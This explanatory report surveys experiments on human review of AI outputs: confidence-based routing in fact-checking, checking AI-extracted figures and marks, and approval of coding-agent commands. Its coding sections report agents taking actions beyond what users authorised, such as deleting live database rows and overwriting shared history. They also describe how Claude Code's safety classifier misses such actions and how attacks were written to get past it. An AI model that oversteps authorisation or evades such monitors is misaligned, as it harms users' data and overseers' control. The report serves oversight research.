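When the AI's estimate was 50%, meaning it was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time. They were more accurate than the AI whenever its estimate was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have done better to accept its answer. The recommended approach is therefore to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's estimate.

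The shortcut assumes that people respond only to the probability they see, whatever happens to the other cases. A second experiment checked this by having people judge statements under five arrangements. All five results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions from the first experiment. The table shows four of them, plus the AI alone. Average times count automated statements as taking zero seconds.

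| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 s |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 s |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 s |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 s |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 s |

Routing by confidence was the most accurate arrangement and took less than half as much human time as full review. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases made almost no difference, since an estimate near 50% gives little indication of which way to rule. Quotations might have helped more, but people in this experiment saw only a number.

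If a law or an organisation's rules require a person to make every decision, it is worth showing them the estimate. Doing so raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, and a three-level signal worked as well as an exact probability. But accuracy was still slightly lower than when the AI made every decision.

### Less effort and too much self-confidence

People put less effort into statements when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on statements it rated certainly true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true, and they were less likely to look things up. This apparent automation complacency explains little of the lost accuracy, because the drop in effort barely reduced the quality of people's own information, except on statements the AI rated very likely false.

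The larger problem was that people trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to give the AI enough weight would add only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI's evidence far too little weight but did not overrate their own.

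People relied on the AI too much in the Google DeepMind experiments and too little in this one. Google DeepMind's participants saw a fluent argument for the AI's verdict, which is probably more persuasive than the percentage shown here. They also judged sentences on which the AI was often wrong, whereas people in this experiment lost most by overruling the AI when it was confident. Both mistakes are reasons to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and to hide its verdict from the person who decides the rest.

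### What a stronger AI leaves for people

The same curve can predict the best mix for a newer model without another experiment on people. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements. With web access, Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the older GPT-4o.

The best arrangement would still send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. But people would be only slightly better than the AI on most of those, and the gain over full automation would shrink to about 0.4 percentage points, or about four more correct rulings per 1,000 statements. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

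These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. People might defer more to a model with a better reputation, or make better use of the sources it found for them.

Some of the errors counted against Sol were due to faults in the answer key. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the key and found that the key's answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. If that small sample is typical, Sol's true error rate is nearer 5% than 14%. With an error rate that low, measuring whether a reviewer improves on the AI requires a more reliable answer key than the one people made for this test.

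## Checking figures and grades produced by AI

In the fact-checking experiments, people accepted more of the AI's mistakes once they had seen its reasoning and verdict. In many jobs the reviewer can't avoid seeing the verdict, because the AI has filled in an answer for them to accept or correct. An accounts clerk might check the total that software has read from an invoice, or a teacher might check the mark that software has given an exercise. Both have everything they need to check the answer in front of them.

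A false alarm in this kind of work is a false correction, the rejection of a right answer. It can do damage if the reviewer then replaces the correct figure with a wrong one.

### Emissions figures with the source in view

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) had 2,784 people, recruited online, check numbers that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten screens. On one, the AI's figure for a company's 2020 "Scope 3" emissions (indirect ones, such as those from business travel) was 533 tonnes, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The screen also showed the company's own table and the rules for choosing the right number.

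The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. They measured performance on the last seven screens, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. People judged about two-thirds of these correctly, while someone who rejected all seven would have scored 57%.

People caught 82% of garbled numbers, such as those with a wrong digit, and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke one of the rules, which cover matters such as whether a figure includes the whole company. Only 21% recognised that a figure for BlackBerry was correct, because doing so took specialist knowledge of how companies count emissions from electricity. Having the source in view makes it easy for reviewers to compare two numbers, but it doesn't help much if they don't understand what the numbers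 mean.

### The cost of correcting an error

Beck and colleagues randomly varied three features of the task. Some participants had to enter the correct value when they flagged an error, while others only had to flag it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%.

| Change to the task | Errors caught | False corrections | Accuracy |
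|---|---|---|---|
| Having to enter the correct value | Fewer | Fewer | 68%, against 66% without |
| First three suggestions all wrong, not all right | No meaningful change | Slightly more, perhaps by chance | No meaningful change |
| Chance of a bonus | No meaningful change | Slightly more, but too few to matter | No meaningful change |

People rejected fewer suggestions when they had to enter a value to reject one, which made rejecting more work than accepting. This let more errors through, which Beck and colleagues emphasise, but people also rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy did not fall. It rose slightly in the simple comparison, but not in a model that adjusted for differences between participants.

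The extra work might look even better in a working system, where most suggestions are right. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, accuracy can hold steady only if the rate of false corrections falls by a third more than the rate of missed errors rises. Suppose people miss 3 percentage points more of the errors and wrongly reject 4 points fewer of the correct figures. Among 1,000 figures of which 50 are wrong, they would miss one or two more errors and make 38 fewer false corrections. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed error does.

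The reason false corrections fell is less clear. People may have avoided the extra typing, whether or not the AI was right. Or they may have looked for the correct value and found that the AI had already given it. The finding also comes from only three correct suggestions, so one confusing table could have strongly affected it.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them. Flagging an error would then take no more effort than accepting a figure, and the second group could catch some of the false alarms.

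### Giving a reason for either choice

Requiring extra effort from reviewers can improve their checking if the requirement covers accepting as well as rejecting. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this in *Think Before You Accept* with 129 students on a data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1. The researchers instructed the model to make four of them bad, for example by citing a made-up theory or recommending irrelevant data. Half of the students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the other half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

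Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the bad suggestions, while the others accepted 65%. They also accepted slightly more of the good ones, 86% against 81%, though that difference could be due to chance. If we treat rejecting a bad suggestion as a hit, these averages correspond to a rise in sensitivity (d′) from about 0.5 to 1.3. The students who gave reasons were better at telling good suggestions from bad, whereas Beck's participants mainly became less willing to reject anything.

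Students took longer to achieve this improvement, with the median time for the eight decisions rising from two minutes to five, excluding students who accepted everything. Many of the reasons were thin, such as "worth adding", and some students gave the same phrase for every bad suggestion. A clerk with hundreds of figures to check might soon start pasting in a stock reason. Tao and colleagues did not test a version that required reasons only for rejections, so the contrast with the emissions experiment is only indirect evidence of where the effort should fall.

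### First impressions and bonuses

Beck and colleagues expected the first three suggestions to affect how people treated the rest. They cite earlier work by Nourani and colleagues, in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. In the emissions task, the early suggestions made no meaningful difference.

People may have judged each table on its own, or their opinions of AI may have been too firm for three examples to change. Some may not have noticed the early errors and so had no reason to lose trust. Three screens is also a much shorter run than those that produced complacency in the laboratory, so we can infer little from the result about a reviewer whose software has been right for months.

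The bonus may have failed because it was small and most people had little chance of winning it. Beck and colleagues also suspect that participants were already trying hard and that the difficult tables were beyond them. But a larger incentive also failed in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, where people could double their pay and still followed the AI's wrong verdicts. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) similarly reports that money made people more accurate only when they had no AI advice. People who try harder may still believe that the AI's answer is their best guide.

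### People who distrust AI

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the emissions task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, but also made more false corrections. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI.

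The survey came first, so people could not have adjusted their answers to fit their behaviour. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a similar link in a different classification task, where people who accepted more of an AI's biased advice were more likely to trust AI in healthcare (a correlation of 0.35). Neither result shows that making someone more sceptical would make them a better reviewer, since sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

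Suspicion also helped in the emissions task because more than half of the suggestions that counted were wrong. With software that is right 95% of the time, a sceptic would have far fewer errors to catch and far more correct figures to reject by mistake. An employer who hired sceptics because of this experiment could end up with less accurate records.

### Agreement created by the suggestion

Everyone in the emissions experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show what people would have answered without them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included an unaided group. The study's 410 participants read excerpts from community conversations and chose labels for the themes in each one, such as mistrust of vaccines. In the main experiment, some worked without suggestions, while others saw labels from GPT-4, either as a list or already highlighted on the form.

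Five people read each excerpt. When readers couldn't see the AI's labels, a majority chose about 40% of those labels. When readers could see them, a majority chose between 81% and 87%. All five chose 8% of the AI's labels without seeing them and 38% when the form highlighted them. Seeing the labels didn't save time, although readers who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how helpful they were.

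These labels are partly a matter of opinion, so moving towards the AI's choice is not necessarily a mistake. But it makes human approval a poor measure of the AI's quality. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 0.47 against the majority labels of people who had worked alone, and at 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. A company that judges its software by how rarely reviewers correct it could overestimate the software's quality for the same reason.

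One group saw the heading "Suggested tags from AI" and another saw only "Suggested tags". The two groups agreed with the AI to a similar extent, but people may well assume that an unexplained suggestion on a screen came from a computer. A better test of the label would be to tell some people that the suggestions came from a colleague.

### Teachers and a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran that test with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with five answers, a list showing which were correct, and an existing mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the 5 came from either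 a colleague or an AI system.

The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| Mark the teacher saw | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

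When the mark was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22% larger under the AI label, a difference of 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. The simple averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The effect is modest by either measure, but teachers had no good reason to treat the marks differently, because the work and the mark were identical apart from the label.

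When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, though that estimate alone is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both groups together, they found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

The gaps are large under either label, given that teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers. Some probably stayed close to 5 because it was the suggested score. Others may have had their own marking habits, such as a reluctance to give anyone a 2. No group marked the exercise without a suggested score, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

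### Why only the harsh marks?

Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness makes an AI look competent. Teachers rated the source of the 5, either the AI or a colleague, on qualities including ability and responsibility, and the researchers attribute most of the effect on harsh marks to these two ratings. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the ratings, because teachers considered the AI less able than the colleague in both situations. Teachers also gave the ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice.

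The comparison with a colleague allows another explanation. Teachers may have been quicker to overrule a colleague who seemed unfair to a student, rather than especially trusting of the AI. They might suspect a strict colleague, but not software, of being in a bad mood.

In an interview for Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026), Megalokonomou said that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the teachers' low average opinion of AI doesn't show whether the most distrustful among them corrected more.

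The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the younger, more qualified and more tech-confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. That claim goes further than the evidence, which shows how teachers' responses differed between the two labels, not how often each group corrected the AI. Some of the differences between groups could also be due to chance.

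### Errors in ordinary work

Both experiments contained far more errors than most working systems produce. Every mark the teachers saw was wrong, as were four of the seven emissions figures that counted. At work, people might catch a smaller share of errors because errors are rarer there, just as baggage screeners catch a smaller share of weapons when weapons are rare. The sessions were also short, with ten tables in one experiment and a single exercise in the other, so neither tested how people review late in a long day. On the other hand, an accountant who regularly checks emissions figures would know the rules much better than the online participants did.

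A high error rate may be realistic for essays. University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that leading AI models, tested on more than 750 undergraduate essays, gave the same degree class as human markers only about half the time. Some of these disagreements may not be the AI's mistake, since human markers also disagree with each other. But the researchers concluded that AI marking "underestimates brilliance", which would mean that it marks the best students too harshly. In the Greek experiment, it was harsh marks that teachers corrected less when they thought an AI had given them.

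## Approving and reviewing the work of coding agents

A coding agent acts on a real computer as it works, so it can do damage before anyone sees the finished result, unlike a wrong mark, which does no harm until someone acts on it and which a teacher can change before then.

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that can edit files and run commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) describes the usual cycle. A developer opens the agent in a project folder and types a request, such as adding a search box to a website. The model replies with an instruction to open a file or run a test. The program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which issues another instruction. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times. The agent can usually open, change or delete anything its user can, including files outside the project.

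A person can check this work at three points. Before starting, the agent can write a plan for the user to approve or send back. Mistakes are easy to fix at this stage, but a plan leaves out most of the details. While the agent works, the program can pause before each risky command and ask for permission. This comes in time to prevent damage, but it interrupts the user and shows a single step out of context. Afterwards, the user can read the finished code, which contains everything the agent wrote, but this review comes too late to prevent damage such as a deleted database.

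### What an approval rate measures

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex and review plans more carefully.

Reviewers who approve 97% of commands may well be careless, but that rate alone doesn't show how well they review. Suppose 2 commands in 1,000 are harmful. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those two and approve 99.8%, which looks even more careless. A reviewer who refused 30 commands at random would approve 97% and probably let both harmful ones through. To judge the reviewers, we need to know which commands they refused.

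The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that users read them more closely either, because a plan contains many decisions. Suppose a plan has 16 decisions and a user objects to each one 3% of the time, the same rate as for commands. The chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. People also send plans back for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a simpler design.

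Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest more informative measures. An organisation could check whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. It could also plant known errors, like the test items used at airports. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these measures are workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to rate staff.

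According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off approval prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of those rules allow any program written in the Python programming language, and a Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command can.

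### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic also ran an experiment with a planted error. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them only that it was a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did nothing, because only the text on the screen had changed.

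The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. A classifier, an AI program that reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
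|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier therefore raised detection by about half a percentage point, and someone would have to answer every prompt in every session to get that gain.

People also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked, but only 6 of the 116 it missed (5.2%). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. These commands were probably harder for people to recognise as well.

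The experiment does not report how often either side raised false alarms, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Separate tests suggest that this classifier is much more selective. When Anthropic ran an earlier version on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

### Detection after fifty prompts

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. The rate fell to about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

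This resembles the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. If the command appeared at about the same time in each session, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would tend to be the fastest clickers, who may have been careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether the command's timing was random. Attention probably did fall during the sessions, but perhaps by less than the drop from 17% to 5% suggests.

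The overall figure of 13.6% is also only a rough guide to ordinary work. None of the testers' own files were at risk, so they had less reason to read the prompts than someone working on a real project. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. A harmful command at work may also look routine, unlike the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous.

Anthropic was also testing its own product just before making it the default, and the company benefits if customers trust the classifier. An outside vendor recorded the answers, but Anthropic chose the comparison. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that the classifier would probably still do better in a fairer test on obviously dangerous commands. How well it compares with a careful developer facing an ambiguous command is less certain.

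In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to approve everything, but notes that it misses 11%. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, and wants independent confirmation that Anthropic has dealt with it. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 such attacks against recent Claude models with the classifier on, and none succeeded. But without the classifier or any permission prompts, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded, so we can learn little from this test about how much the classifier helps.

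### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the classifier in real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

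These are shares of flagged sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1,000 sessions with manual approval and 2,625 with the classifier, and 63 in each group were seriously harmful. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The result is consistent with the classifier preventing harm, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

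### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains which actions the classifier checks. The agent can read files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project without one, because the developer can usually undo those changes. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

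The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files the agent has read. Leaving out the explanations means that a persuasive but wrong justification can't sway the classifier the way the AI's reasoning swayed people in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study. Leaving out the files keeps the classifier from seeing instructions an attacker has hidden in them.

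The check has two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags a command, a slower second stage reasons about the same material and may clear it.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage, like a person doing flagged-only review, sees only flagged actions. It can remove flags but not add them, so it can't lower the share of misses. Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid interrupting one harmless action in twelve.

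The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These were real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee had authorised, and either the employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. Because people had already caught some of these actions, the set can't be used to compare people with the classifier.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change. The agent might then overwrite the project's shared history, which the user never mentioned.

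Users have an advantage here because they know what they meant. The paid testers had little chance to use that advantage in the experiment, because an obviously dangerous command was wrong whatever they had in mind. A developer who reads the prompt might therefore catch more of the classifier's misses than the testers did. But when the classifier wrongly concludes that the user consented, it allows the action without showing a prompt.

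A blocked action doesn't usually go to a person either. The classifier sends its reason back to the agent, which tries to find a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. People therefore see the cases where the agent is blocked repeatedly, which are not necessarily the ones where the classifier is most likely to be wrong.

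Anthropic has since improved the classifier. It now checks whether a project is public before the agent sends code there, and whether a command would destroy unsaved work. The changes reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7% on attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote to get past it.

An outside test of the March version was much less favourable. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios, partly because many of those actions were file edits that skip the classifier. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the figure isn't an estimate for everyday work.

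In March, Anthropic wrote that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved every action. In August, it still recommended that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers rely on). Testers in the experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they were answering many prompts in a row. The experiment didn't test how well people check a single database change that could take down a company's service, which is a very different task.

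### The same command with different effects

Even a careful reviewer may not be able to judge a command from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes "make clean && make", a standard pair of commands. Instructions stored in the project determine what "clean" deletes, so the same command that removes temporary files in one project could remove something the user needs in another.

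The researchers tested approval systems on this problem by pairing dangerous tasks with safe twins. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but the tool that the command ran was harmful in one and harmless in the other. AI approvers that relied on the text blocked both the dangerous commands and their safe twins. Predicting a command's effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while observing the actual effects reduced both. The proposed system, which used observed effects, blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins.

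These approvers were AI models, but people reading the same text would face the same problem. Reading "make clean && make" more slowly doesn't reveal what "clean" will delete. A stricter reviewer would refuse more of the dangerous commands and more of their safe counterparts, which changes the criterion without improving sensitivity.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or leaking files or of flaws that could let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not give enough information for a sensible decision; a few involved both. One agent asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks like an ordinary installation but can run any code in that file.

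In the reports, 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks with a known outcome caused losses that the user could not fully recover, so a later review would sometimes come too late. The reports can't show how often agents cause harm, because people are more likely to report dramatic failures.

Zhong and colleagues propose holding an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user has reviewed them. The agent can work without interruption, and at the end the user sees which files it added, changed or deleted, then accepts or discards the result. The user must still give approval before the agent reads something sensitive, such as a password file, because no one can undo a leak.

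In a test of this approach on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent saw what its commands had done and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage appeared to fit the user's request, so the agent left it for the user to reject. That damage is probably also the hardest for a person to spot. A list of changed files gives a reviewer much better evidence than a command does, but the reviewer still has to notice which change is wrong.

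### Mistakes that pass the tests

As permission prompts become rarer, people have to do more of their checking on the finished code. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the classifier than under the old default. But the classifier looks for dangerous actions, not for mistakes such as a bill that ignores a customer's refund.

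In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find such errors. They gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks that required using a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it had a visible fault, which made an automatic test fail and came with a comment pointing to the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but did not make the test fail. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, try their own examples and question the agent before handing in the result.

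The reviewers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%); one of the 72 tasks had no usable result. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager couldn't use it to tell good reviews from bad ones.

Most participants did more than accept the test result. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got.

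| Stage of the review | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the automatic test | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all of these stages. The largest loss came from checks that were too general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its work. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Ordinary charges would not reveal the problem, but a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a reviewer has to ask what could go wrong with this particular bill.

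In five cases, participants produced the revealing evidence but didn't recognise what it meant. Like the people checking emissions figures, they had the answer on the screen, so showing them more output would not have helped much.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, although the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, which suggests that learning to direct an agent doesn't teach someone to find its mistakes.

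Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This doesn't prove that people find more defects when they check more slowly, because someone who finds one also needs time to fix it.

### After a visible failure

A visible failure gives people a reason to doubt the agent, and Dissanayake and colleagues examined whether that doubt lasts. When the next task contained a silent defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When they did one task with correct code in between, they fixed the defect in 1 of 11 (9%). The difference was barely statistically significant, and the 11 tasks came from six people.

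Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly made people more alert and that one success restored their trust. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed about 40% of the silent defects. If the extra alertness had simply worn off, the six people should have returned to about that rate, but theirs was 9%. Chance probably explains part of the gap. Task difficulty may explain some too, since participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the defects depending on the task, though the gap remained after adjusting for this.

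The 50% found straight after a failure is more usefully compared with the roughly 40% found beforehand. The difference is small and so were the groups, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that a visible failure makes people better at finding the next silent one.

The evidence for the effect of feedback is somewhat better. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done on a fuller set of tests. They had fixed 28% of the silent defects in those tasks, and fixed 51% in the next round. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but were better at recognising a defect when they saw it. Practice may explain some of the improvement. One participant, who had been sure that all three solutions were right, said that learning of a failure made them suspect the tasks might contain traps.

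Developers seldom get such prompt feedback at work. A customer may never discover the missing refund, or may discover it months later, when the developer who approved the code may not remember reviewing it. Planting known errors in the code developers review, and revealing them soon afterwards, would give them some of that feedback.

### How developers decide what to read

The participants in that experiment had only six short functions to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents at work about how they keep up with much more code. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. These interviews are a good source of ideas about how developers review code, but they can't show how common each habit is.

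The developers did much of their checking before the agent wrote anything. They listed actions the agent must not take, asked it for a plan, questioned its choices and split large jobs into pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched it work, probably because the pieces were small and it finished quickly. That may be less true of newer agents, which can run for hours.

How much of the finished code the developers read depended on what it was for. One developer, working on software that other teams relied on, said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, as long as someone reviews the prototype before it is turned into a product.

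Between these extremes, developers used shortcuts to avoid reading everything. Several read the plan closely and assumed the code would follow it. This saves a lot of time, but an agent may not keep to its plan. One developer described agents that made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one. Among the 290 reports Zhong and colleagues collected, 38 involved an agent ignoring an instruction, and 28 involved an instruction dropping out of the agent's working memory during a long session. So approving a good plan is useful, but it doesn't replace checking the result.

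Developers also relied on tests. One always asked the agent to run them and show the results, because the results were easier to read than the code. Another thought that people could stop reading the code entirely if the tests captured everything the customer wanted. That condition is very hard to meet. Every silent defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed the automatic test, and participants who wrote a test that revealed a defect first had to think of the requirement that the automatic test left out. If the same agent writes the code and the tests, it may overlook the same requirement in both.

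Some developers skimmed for signs of trouble, such as a function that seemed unnecessary or an important file missing from the agent's summary. Skimming can catch code that looks out of place, but it is much less likely to catch a missing refund, because the surrounding code may look normal.

When a developer asked the agent to fix one problem, it sometimes changed other parts of the code too, so the developer had to review everything again. A tool that showed only what had changed since the last review would reduce this work, although a small change can still break something elsewhere.

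The riskiest shortcut was to trust the agent in areas the developer didn't know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code looked right, but admitted they couldn't judge Go code. Even if such a reviewer is an expert in other languages, they resemble the beginners who found only 17% of the silent defects.

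Another developer gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two AI models may share many of their mistakes, as those in Shi and colleagues' study did. Someone who knows Go would be a better second reviewer than another agent, and could concentrate on the parts where a mistake would do the most damage.

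## Limiting how many flags reach the reviewer

Developers ration their attention when they read only the riskiest code, and software can do some of that rationing beforehand by sending them fewer flags. The case for this goes back at least to *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985). Sorkin and Woods modelled workplaces such as cockpits and power-station control rooms, where an automatic detector alerts a person, who then checks the data and decides whether the alarm is real. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the detector on its own the best balance of misses and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed mathematically that this threshold is not the best one for the detector and the person working together.

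### Why the detector's best threshold can be wrong for the pair

In the earlier example of 10,000 items, 100 of them faulty, the strict setting flags 90 faulty items and 495 sound ones. A looser setting flags 95 faulty items and 990 sound ones. If the machine rejects flagged items without human review, the looser setting stops five more faulty items but also rejects 495 more sound ones. It is the better choice if missing one faulty item does more harm than rejecting 99 sound ones.

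Adding a reviewer with unlimited time strengthens the case for the looser setting, because the reviewer clears most of the false alarms. Those false alarms then add a little work instead of causing items to be wrongly rejected.

But real reviewers have limited time. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer can spend 49 seconds on each of 585 flags, or 27 seconds on each of 1,085. The share of flags that are correct also falls from 15% to 9%, and people miss more targets when targets are rarer.

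Suppose the reviewer confirms 90% of the correct flags at the strict setting but only 80% at the looser one. Together, the machine and reviewer then catch 81 faults at the strict setting and 76 at the looser one, even though the machine flags more faults at the looser setting. The looser setting catches more faults only if the reviewer confirms more than about 85% of its correct flags, and a designer can't measure that rate by testing only the machine.

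The model also allows for the same noise misleading both the person and the detector, which reduces what review can add.

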